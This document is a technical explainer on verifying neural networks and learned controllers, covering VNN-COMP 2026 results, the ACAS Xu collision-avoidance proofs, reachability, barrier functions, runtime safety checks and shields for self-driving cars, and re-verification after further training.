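An annual competition best shows what verifiers can handle. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 94 per cent of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. One further answer was marked as incorrect or unsupported.

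| What the networks do | Weights | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify simple controllers as safe | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36, all by counterexample |
| Classify small photographs (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Classify small photographs (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
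| Classify large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The two sets of small photographs leave out many easy cases, so these figures overstate how hard a typical photograph is to verify. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its units in a fixed state. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems with networks for small photographs. Many of these problems were chosen because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds on them or had failed to solve them.

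The traffic-sign result is more worrying for anyone who wants to put such a network in a car. In each of 45 problems, the tools had to determine whether the network would still recognise a sign after small changes to the pixels. No tool proved that it would in any of them, and α,β-CROWN found a change that misled the network in 36. These networks are unusual because most of their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result doesn't apply to all sign recognition.

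### ACAS Xu and the proofs of 2017

The aircraft networks in the table come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, the system chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

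The original design stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and remaining time (nine values). Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

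Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also responds to situations between those simulated. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties covering whole ranges of situations. Two properties required the networks never to report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. It also proved for 41 of the 45 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. That took 110 hours of computing, and the checks on the other four networks timed out.

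Two properties failed. The first required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. Verification had revealed a badly chosen requirement, which is a validation problem. The second failure was a real defect, because after a "weak left" advisory, and with a large vertical separation, one network could issue an advisory that the lookup table would not have given. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

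The tools have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

### Why correct decisions can still lead to a collision

None of these proofs establishes that the aircraft miss each other. For example, a controller could satisfy the requirement never to report "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead by alternating weak left and weak right turns every second, and the aircraft would still collide. To rule this out, a proof has to include the motion of both aircraft, which Katz and colleagues named as a direction for further work.

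*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same distinction for all learned policies. Step-wise methods check one decision at a time, while multi-step methods check the policy together with its environment.

The first closed-loop studies of aircraft collision avoidance covered only part of the problem. One proved safety for a simplified system similar to ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and both aircraft at fixed speeds, and needed 227 hours of processor time. Others verified the full-size networks, but only for particular scenarios with few starting positions.

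Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the networks across their whole operating range. To make the task as easy for the networks as they reasonably could, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can hardly be trusted under worse ones.

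Bak and Tran's method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. That leaves a finite number of inputs, so the verifier can run a network of any size or structure on each one. They then worked backwards from all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same height, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated which states one second earlier could have led there, and repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a valid start, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart.

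The search found a route to a near-collision, usually in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the jump abruptly changes the network's input.

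Many of the unsafe encounters involve a slow drone and a fast intruder, but a system could have avoided at least the head-on ones. If the drone flies at 100 feet a second and the intruder at 1,200, they take about 47 seconds to meet. A strong turn held for 30 seconds would take the drone about 1,900 feet to the side.

Bak and Tran also obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, and checks the distance between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet a second each would cross the danger zone in half a second, so a near-collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran acknowledge this simplification and point to established methods for removing it.

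Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 near-collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when the height difference was changing, so most of those batches contained none. These findings show that a network can satisfy many proved properties and still steer an aircraft into danger. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

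### Reachable sets and why their bounds loosen

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from all the states the system might start in. They calculate an enclosure of the reachable set, meaning a region that contains every state the system could reach within a given time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which bounds the commands the network could give, works out where the system could move while the command stays constant, and repeats this for the next interval. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. Otherwise, its safety is undecided, because the real system may never reach the unsafe states in the enclosure.

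Enclosures can grow quickly even when the real system settles. Suppose a cart starts between −1 and 1, and at each step the controller moves it by −0.5 times its position. The true range halves at each step and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the command as unrelated, so it adds a position of up to 1 to a command of up to 0.5 and gets ±1.5 after the first step. After ten steps, the bound is about ±58.

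Enclosing the reachable set in an upright box also loses the relationships between coordinates. If the set is a square and the motion rotates it by 45 degrees, the box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Rotating and boxing the result ten times makes the sides 32 times as long, although the true set stays the same size. *Closing the Loop* (2026) attributes the looseness of step-by-step methods to the loss of these relationships across time and between coordinates.

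Symbolic methods keep the relationships by expressing later states in terms of the starting state. For the cart, they would record that the command is always −0.5 times the position, so the bound would be exact, but the calculation is larger. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that engineers can either apply a one-step bound T times or bound a single formula containing T copies of the system. The second option gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls scalability the key challenge for symbolic methods. *Closing the Loop* therefore starts with a fast step-by-step pass to get rough ranges, then refines them symbolically.

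### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A proof over ten seconds doesn't cover the eleventh. For a machine that runs indefinitely, engineers can look for a *barrier function*, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in the next state, under every disturbance the model allows

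By induction, B never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This argument requires checking only one step, but for every state where B(x) ≤ 0. The proof for following distances on a motorway uses the same style of argument.

If gusts of wind can push the cart up to 0.5 in either direction at each step, the function B(x) = |x| − 1 works as a barrier, because a cart within ±1 moves to at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the gusts reach 0.6, this barrier fails, because a cart at 1 could be blown to 1.1. A barrier at 1.2 works, since 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but it proves safety only if positions up to 1.2 are acceptable.

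A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. For the cart without wind, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value with each step. Because V never rises, the system can't leave any region where V is below a fixed value. V can therefore also serve as a barrier if such a region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

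Finding the function is the hard part, and a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Researchers now often train a second network to act as B or V, then use the tools described above to verify that it meets the conditions. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Verification is currently manageable for small systems. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 12 problems about learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables, proving half and refuting half.

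Another 80 problems concerned Lyapunov functions for a small drone. Two tools solved all 80, proving 68 of them, while no other tool proved any. However, these problems model the drone's flight with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so engineers would have to bound the network's error separately.

### Sound and probabilistic guarantees

A sound method treats a one-in-a-trillion input the same as a common one. Marzari and colleagues contrast such formal methods with probabilistic ones, which can handle larger problems but give weaker guarantees.

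Some probabilistic methods bound how often a property fails instead of checking whether it ever fails. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. These bounds are useful when a property is known to fail, because a single counterexample doesn't show whether the failures cover half the input range or a tiny part of it. The bounds depend on the assumed probabilities of the inputs.

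Other methods rely on random samples. In *conformal prediction*, an engineer might run a system in 999 random situations and record a danger score for each. If the next situation comes from the same source, the chance that its score exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 scores is equally likely to be the highest. This argument doesn't depend on the size of the network, and NNV, one of the competing tools, offers it for networks too large for its sound methods.

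The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all sets of 999 situations the engineer might have drawn. For 95 per cent confidence in one particular set, the rule of three gives 3 in 1,000. Neither figure applies if the system moves to a new city or an attacker chooses the inputs.

Marzari and colleagues report how much time a weaker guarantee can save. The task was to map all the inputs for which an aircraft collision-avoidance network gives an unsafe output. An exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, an approximate method, mapped 91 per cent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds without error, and a probabilistic method mapped nearly as much in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06 per cent. A fast, approximate map suits a developer who wants to know where the network needs more training, but in a safety case the unmapped 9 per cent matters most.

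### Choosing a method and reading a claimed proof

The choice of method depends on the property to be proved. If a single output can cause harm, bound propagation with branch and bound is a good starting point, and it scaled better than exact solvers in the survey's comparisons. Solver-based search suits debugging because it gives developers a concrete failure to study. If harm depends on movement over time, a closed-loop method is necessary. Reachable sets suit a manoeuvre of known length, such as a landing, and barrier functions suit a machine that runs all day. For a controller with only a few inputs, rounding the inputs to a grid is attractive because it works with any kind of network.

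All closed-loop proofs need a model of the environment, which may be the hardest thing to obtain, for instance when the environment is a patient receiving a drug. Without a trustworthy model, the only option may be to sample real operation, which can support only modest safety targets. Marzari and colleagues add that multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks, so buyers have little basis for comparing the claims of rival tools.

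A claimed proof often covers less than its title suggests, and the first thing to check is the set of inputs it covers. One group of networks in the 2026 competition recognises objects from a moving camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in that group. Those properties cover tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, and a robot rolling across a room would exceed that range almost immediately.

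The network that researchers verify may also differ from the one in the product. The competition's version of YOLO, a popular object detector, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification feasible. Proofs about this version help researchers improve their tools, but they don't apply to the detectors in use.

The number of undecided cases also matters, because a developer who reports no counterexamples in 1,000 problems may have proved 990 of them or only 90. In the competition, the tool SobolBox reports some properties as holding because its sampling found no violation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

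Most proofs about image networks cover small changes to particular images. A proof for 200 photographs applies only to images very similar to those 200, and a camera on the road will almost never record those exact photographs again.

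## Checking each decision while the system runs

A car in service needs a proof only for the situation it is in and the next few seconds, not for every situation it might meet. Pek, Koschi and Althoff use 63 quantities, such as positions, speeds and lane widths, to describe a traffic scene with ten other road users and five lanes in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. If each quantity could take only 20 values, there would be about 10⁸² different scenes. A program in the car has to examine only one scene at a time, but it must finish before the car acts.

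Such a test is a runtime check. In the most developed designs, the learned part proposes an action, the check tests it, and a simpler fallback takes over if the proposal fails. The test doesn't depend on how the learned part arrived at its proposal, so the network can be any size, and if it performs badly, the system is useless but still safe.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that holds 10 metres of water. It chooses a new inflow once a minute, and a runtime check tests each choice. The level sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, and an emergency closure of the valve takes two minutes. A bad choice therefore has three minutes to do damage, one until the next check and two while the valve closes. The highest level the water could reach is:

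sensor reading + 0.1 + 3 × inflow

At a reading of 8.6 metres, an inflow of 0.5 metres a minute could bring the water to 8.6 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 10.2 metres, so the proposal fails. An inflow of 0.4 metres a minute could bring it to 9.9 metres at most, so the proposal passes. The formula includes the full inflow until the valve has shut completely. If the tank is already filling faster than the controller proposes, the formula has to use the current rate, because the valve can't slow the water at once.

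The whole loop has six steps:

1. Read the level and add the sensor's possible error.
2. Take the controller's proposed inflow for the next minute.
3. Calculate how high the water could rise if the proposal ran for a minute and an emergency closure followed.
4. If the result is at most 10 metres and arrives in time, carry out the proposal.
5. Otherwise, start the emergency closure, or continue it.
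6. Repeat after a minute.

The safety argument depends on step 3, which tests each proposal together with the closure that might have to follow it. Suppose the water starts below 10 metres with the valve shut, so that leaving it shut is safe. Whenever a proposal passes, the calculation has shown that closing the valve a minute later will keep the water in the tank. If the next proposal also passes, the same is true for another minute. If it fails, the system starts closing the valve, which the previous check showed to be safe. By induction, the system always has a safe option, however badly the controller behaves.

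In the example, the true level lies between 8.5 and 8.7 metres. After a minute at 0.4 metres per minute, it lies between 8.9 and 9.1, and the sensor shows at least 8.8. Another minute at the same rate could then raise the level to 8.8 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 10.1 metres, so the proposal fails the check and the valve closes. The water stops at 9.9 metres or lower.

Checking only one minute ahead would not be enough. If the true level is 8.7 metres and the controller repeatedly requests a rise of 0.5 metres, the water reaches 9.2 and then 9.7 metres, and both steps pass the check. The check rejects the next request, but the closing valve can still let in another metre of water, enough to overflow the tank.

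### Legal safety on the road

The check on a car's decisions has to allow for what other road users might do. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for *legal safety* in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

This is close to the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model with the formula for following distances. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other people following common-sense rules, which they may not do. The objection also applies to legal safety, which relies on other people following traffic law. However, the Munich method can stop assuming that a person will follow a rule once that person has visibly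 broken it.

The check begins by calculating every place each road user could occupy over the next few seconds. Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that a car has limited acceleration, doesn't reverse in its lane, stops accelerating at a set speed and changes only into lanes that run in the same direction. Drivers behind must keep their distance. Uncertainty about a road user's present position enlarges the region it could occupy from the start. According to *The accident preventers*, the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the work, simplified models make the calculation fast enough. The simplified cars and pedestrians can move more freely than real ones, so the regions still include every real movement.

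These regions grow quickly. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², and stops accelerating at 13.9 m/s, its possible positions span about 5 metres of road after one second, 16 metres after two and 30 metres after three. With several cars nearby, the regions may soon cover the whole road, and no long plan could pass.

The check therefore approves only the beginning of a plan. It finds the last moment on the proposed path when the car could still escape by braking or swerving. From that point, it plans a fallback path that avoids every region other road users could occupy. The fallback must end with the car stopped in a safe place or at a safe distance behind another vehicle. If the approved section and its fallback are both ready before the deadline, the car stores them and starts along the new path. Otherwise, it continues with the section and fallback it stored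 earlier.

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) uses the same kind of induction as for the tank to prove that a car starting in a safe state remains legally safe. A stored fallback remains valid when the traffic changes because it already allows for every lawful change.

The last moment to escape depends on the manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff calculate the time needed to swerve into the next lane as:

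t = √(2d / a) + reaction time

Here d is the sideways distance and a the greatest sideways acceleration. With the values from the test drives (d = 3.5 metres, a = 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds), swerving takes 1.24 seconds. At 13.9 m/s, the car covers about 17 metres in that time. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² after the same reaction time takes about 28 metres, so the car can leave swerving until later than braking. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving. The check also has to confirm that there is a free lane to swerve into.

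### What the Munich experiments found

Pek tried the method on three traffic situations he had recorded in and around Munich. In one, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. For about three seconds, the check could not rule out a collision, and the fallback brought the car to a stop at the junction. Once a cyclist had passed, the check showed that the turn was safe, and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming vehicles. In another, the car moved into a gap in dense traffic. Its first fallback would have returned it to its old lane, but 0.6 seconds later it could safely complete the lane change, and it never used a fallback.

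In the remaining scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone suddenly crossed the road. The method's rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing cars, so the standard prediction would have left this movement out. Pek removed the rule in advance so that the prediction would include the possibility that the man might cross, and the check then slowed the car. He suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to remove such rules. The man's safety would then depend on that program's decisions, which the proof doesn't cover.

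Pek also replaced the motion planner with one that ignored all other road users. The car still executed only safe paths in the junction and pedestrian scenarios, but it braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction. In the pedestrian scenario, it switched repeatedly between its plan and the fallback, and its average speed was 6.36 m/s, compared with 6.09 m/s with a sensible planner.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues conclude from their urban scenarios that the technique "can drastically reduce the number of traffic accidents". A few replayed situations are not enough to measure such a reduction. Other road users in a replay keep to their recorded movements, so they don't react when the car brakes suddenly. The evidence better supports the claim that the loop works with real sensor data and different planners.

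The team also ran 127 experiments with a BMW on a fenced test site in August 2018. For safety, the obstacles were a foam car and a foam pedestrian, and a computer simulated any moving traffic. In one set-up, a deliberately bad planner set random speeds and made the BMW weave from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards the foam car, at a speed of about 10 m/s, and the fallback stopped it just in front of the obstacle. The BMW remained safe in all the experiments. By the rule of three, 127 trials without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 2.4 per cent, so most of the confidence has to come from the theorem and its assumptions.

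In Pek and Althoff's later study of ordinary driving, the prediction took an average of 20.1 milliseconds and planning the fallback took 16.1. In three of the test-site scenarios, verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds on a computer slowed down to save energy. TUM's statement that sensor data is evaluated "every millisecond" therefore can't refer to the complete check. In the Munich recordings, the car's picture of its surroundings was updated only about five times a second, which left ample time for an average calculation.

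### Other ways to correct a proposal

A car needs a new fallback for each traffic situation, but many machines can use the same one throughout. The *Simplex architecture* pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, trusted one. Engineers work out in advance the region from which the trusted controller is sure to succeed, and a switch gives that controller charge of the machine before it can leave the region. For its pendulum, DFKI had a learned controller and a conventional one proven to succeed from a certain set of starting states. A switch could have let the learned controller act as long as its next action kept the pendulum within that set.

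Simplex hands over the whole task, whereas other designs change a single action. Computer scientists often call such a component a *shield*. It can correct the learned controller in several ways:

- *Action replacement* substitutes an action already known to be safe.
- *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal.
- *Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses.

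Replacement is the easiest to build, because the shield only has to test one proposed action and have one safe alternative available. Projection stays closer to the controller's proposal, but finding the closest safe action may be slow. Masking requires the whole set of safe actions before each choice, which is practical for choosing between changing lanes and staying in lane, but harder for a continuous range of steering angles and accelerations.

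A *control barrier filter* usually works by projection. It uses a barrier function B, which is at most zero in safe states, and limits how fast B can approach zero. For the tank, B can be the highest level the water would reach if the valve started closing now, minus the 10-metre limit. If the reading is 8.6 metres and the current inflow is 0.3 metres a minute, B = 8.7 + 2 × 0.3 − 10 = −0.7. If the filter lets B cover at most half the remaining distance to zero each minute, B may rise to −0.35 in the next minute. After a minute at a new inflow q, B would be 8.7 + 3q − 10, so q can be at most about 0.32 metres a minute. The water rises more slowly as it nears the limit, which makes an abrupt closure less likely.

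At every step, a *predictive filter* searches for a complete safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. This takes more computing than evaluating a barrier function, but engineers don't have to find a barrier for the entire machine in advance. They still need a set of states in which the plan can safely end. The check for legal safety is a related method, but it keeps the beginning of the proposed path and adds a fallback instead of searching for a nearby action.

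The designs respond differently when the controller asks for 0.5 metres a minute in this situation:

| Design | What happens | What engineers have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The trusted controller takes over, for example by closing the valve | A trusted controller and the region where it works |
| Action replacement | The inflow becomes a preset safe value, such as 0.2 | A test and one safe action |
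| Action projection | The inflow becomes 0.43 | A way to find the closest safe action |
| Action masking | The controller can choose only from 0 to 0.43 | The full set of safe actions |
| Control barrier filter | The inflow becomes 0.32 | A barrier function and a limit on how fast it may rise |
| Predictive filter | The inflow becomes 0.43 | A model, a planner and a safe end state |

### Learning behind a check

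A runtime check can also protect people and equipment while a system learns by trial and error. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that random exploration conflicts with any safety guarantee. Researchers therefore train mostly in simulators, which never match the real world exactly. Methods that account for safety only in the reward are typically unsafe early in training, when the policy is still close to random. Checking every action lets the system explore within safe limits.

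Krasowski's controllers for cars and ships typically learned at least as fast as controllers that received safety information only through their reward. This is plausible because a learner that can't crash spends more of its trials on the task. She also ran two of her methods on hardware to confirm that the checks were fast enough.

If a check replaces a dangerous action during training, the system observes the harmless result of the replacement and may never learn that its own choice was bad. To counter this, developers can record which action was carried out, or subtract a small amount from the reward for every correction. Even then, a controller trained this way may be unsafe without its check, so the check has to remain part of the product.

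### When some risk is acceptable

The shields described so far forbid any action that could lead to disaster within the model, however unlikely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that this rule may block most actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to one of several next states with known probabilities. A shield for such a model could aim to keep the total probability of disaster below a chosen limit, much as a safety standard does.

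A common approach compares each proposed action with the safest one available and blocks it if its risk is higher by more than a set factor. Heck and colleagues show that these comparisons don't guarantee a limit on total risk. For example, if a machine takes a hundred actions in a row, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent.

Remembering earlier risks helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can't always keep the total risk within the limit without interfering with some acceptable policies. In their example, a coin toss in effect sends a robot to one of two junctions, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that ends in a crash. If the acceptable crash probability is 50 per cent, a robot that takes the shortcut only at the left junction meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only at the right.

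To avoid interfering with either robot, the shield would have to allow the shortcut at each junction. A third robot could then take the shortcut at both and crash every time. The shield can't distinguish the robots when they arrive, because it can observe only the current journey, not what the robot would have done after the other result of the toss. So it has to block some choice that would have been acceptable.

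Designers can therefore choose which drawback to accept. A shield built on worst-case assumptions about the unseen branches keeps the risk within the limit, but in the paper's experiments it allowed only the same actions as a shield that permits no risk. One built on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and offers a weaker guarantee. Heck and colleagues also built shields that are restrictive at first and allow more as they collect records of earlier decisions. These kept the full guarantee and were much more permissive, though they could need very large records. All the guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model being right, which is a strong assumption for rare accidents.

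### How the protection can fail

A runtime check is limited by the information it has about the world. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the sensors place a pedestrian half a metre from her true position and report a margin of error that large, the prediction still covers her. But if a neural network misses her altogether, the check may approve a path that hits her. Pek describes his method as "garbage in, safety out" because it can compensate for poor data, but this works only when the stated error margins include the true error.

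A failure of perception may go unnoticed until someone is hurt. If the tank's sensor reads half a metre too low, the true level at a reading of 8.6 is 9.1 metres. An inflow of 0.4 passes the check, and the water can reach 10.3 metres before the valve shuts. A second sensor of a different type could reveal the error. Comparing the measured rise with the known inflow could also reveal it, but only if the error changes over time. Pek's method accounts for hidden traffic by placing imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' view, so the car has to drive as though someone might emerge.

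A missed deadline is easier to handle, because the system can treat a late answer as a refusal. In Pek, Koschi and Althoff's design, a separate memory holds the last approved path, so the car can follow it even if the computer running the check breaks down. Passengers would notice braking for no apparent reason. The check takes longer at a crowded junction than on an empty road, so an average of 36 milliseconds doesn't establish how often this would happen. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff propose starting with a quick, cautious calculation and refining it while time remains. The car then has a usable answer early, although it may be more restrictive than necessary.

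The environment model can also omit something. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) limits its guarantee to the uncertainties and behaviours it models. If a second pipe adds 0.1 metres of water a minute to the tank, an approved inflow of 0.4 can lead to 10.2 metres instead of 9.9, and the level keeps rising after the valve has shut. A car's model might omit a slippery road, which lengthens the stopping distance as worn tyres do, so a car following a fallback plan to stop just short of an obstacle could hit it.

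Engineers can allow for such differences by calculating how far the real car might stray from its planned path. Pek, Koschi and Althoff include this step in their framework. Pek and Althoff mention both this step and the simpler option of treating every obstacle as larger than it is, but study neither. During operation, a monitor can compare each measurement with the range the model predicted. A level or position outside that range is evidence that the model is wrong, and the system can switch to more cautious assumptions if the discrepancy appears early enough.

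Sometimes no safe action is left. The inductive argument rules this out as long as its assumptions hold, so it happens only when one of them has failed or the system started in a bad state. Someone might switch on the tank's controller when the water is already at 9.9 metres and the valve is wide open. On the road, a pedestrian may move in a way that the prediction excluded as unlawful, and even the stored fallback may lead to a collision.

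In one of Pek's recordings, a pedestrian suddenly entered the road and the program found no new fallback that would stop the car within its lane. The human driver solved the problem by moving slightly into the oncoming lane. In an emergency, a system could likewise relax less important rules, such as keeping to its lane, or brake as hard as possible to reduce the impact. Neither option guarantees that nobody gets hurt. Engineers also have to decide where stopping counts as safe, since a stopped car can block an ambulance or be struck from behind.

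### The cost of caution

Like any sound method, a runtime check may refuse safe actions. Pek and Althoff measured how often this would happen in commuter traffic between Munich and Unterschleißheim, a town to the north. A person drove a BMW along the 17-kilometre route four times in March 2019. The researchers later ran the check on the recordings, using the driver's current steering and acceleration as the proposed action. They analysed the 21-minute trip that had the most refusals.

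Of 6,157 checks on that trip, 6,056 passed and 101 failed, a refusal rate of 1.64 per cent. This sounds low, but it amounts to nearly five refusals a minute. They did not all come from separate events, because the program checked almost five times a second and one awkward situation could cause several refusals. Pek and Althoff examined each one by hand:

| Reason for refusal | Number | Their verdict |
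|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The program lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unnecessary |
| The software failed to find an existing solution | 14 | Unnecessary |
| A vehicle turned into a car park missing from the map | 7 | Unnecessary |

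By this count, 54 of the 101 refusals were unnecessary. The 18 cases of uncertain data are debatable. Refusing was right given the program's data, but a passenger who could see an empty road would call it a false alarm. Counting these 18 as unnecessary raises the total to 72.

The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s. Pek and Althoff believe that passengers would not immediately have noticed it. That seems optimistic, since most people would feel the average deceleration of 2.7 m/s² as firm braking. TUM quotes Althoff as saying that simulations showed no loss of driving performance, but the commuter drive suggests a modest loss.

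In a separate study, Pek tested adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, with and without the runtime check on 31 people in a driving simulator. Participants felt significantly safer with the check in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. However, the version with the check also received information about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version ignored, and this may account for some or all of the improvement.

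Better models can reduce unnecessary refusals. The tank's check assumes full inflow for the two minutes that the valve takes to close. If the inflow actually falls steadily to zero, only half as much water enters in that time. Modelling this raises the highest permitted inflow at a reading of 8.6 from 0.43 to 0.65 metres a minute. With the original valve model, checking every ten seconds instead of every minute raises the limit to 0.6. Halving the sensor's error raises it only to 0.45, so a more expensive sensor would be a poor way to make this system less cautious.

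On the road, adding right-of-way rules would bring the largest gain and could prevent 33 of the 54 refusals that Pek and Althoff considered unnecessary. The car could then turn without allowing for the chance that an oncoming driver fails to give way, but the guarantee would no longer cover a collision with a driver who did.

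## Keeping a guarantee when the system goes on learning

A proof about a neural network covers only one particular set of weights. The small network with the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has an output that never exceeds 1, which is below the permitted 1.5. If further training changes the first unit to ReLU(1.2x₁ − x₂), the old proof no longer holds. It relied on this unit being zero whenever x₁ is smaller than x₂, but x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1 now give 0.08. The network is still safe because its output never exceeds 1.2, but establishing this takes a new proof. If the weight on x₁ rises to 1.6 instead, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give an output of 1.6, which exceeds the limit.

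Engineers can verify every new version from scratch, reuse parts of the old proof, let the policy learn freely behind a fixed runtime check, or let the system learn its environment model as well. Each option restricts learning less than the one before.

### Freezing the system and verifying each version

Under the strictest policy, the system does not learn while in service. Developers train a new version elsewhere, freeze it, and release it only if verification succeeds. If verification fails, they have to train again, often with little idea of what to change.

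*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed proof to direct the next round of training. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and are easier to verify than neural networks. A verifier calculates the reachable set step by step. If part of the set becomes unsafe, the program traces that part back to earlier states and starts about half of the new training runs there. It then verifies the retrained tree.

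In one test, the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps. The original trees were provably safe for an average of 63.8 steps, and the retrained ones for at least 92.7. The same procedure without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2. The verifier could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps because it kept running out of memory. The method did better on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, it produced a policy that provably reaches the top from every permitted start, compared with 46 without the counterexamples.

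The experiments also show why a system should be verified after an update even if it scores well in tests. One tree with a nearly perfect average score on the pole task failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A thousand test runs would have had about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding such a failure.

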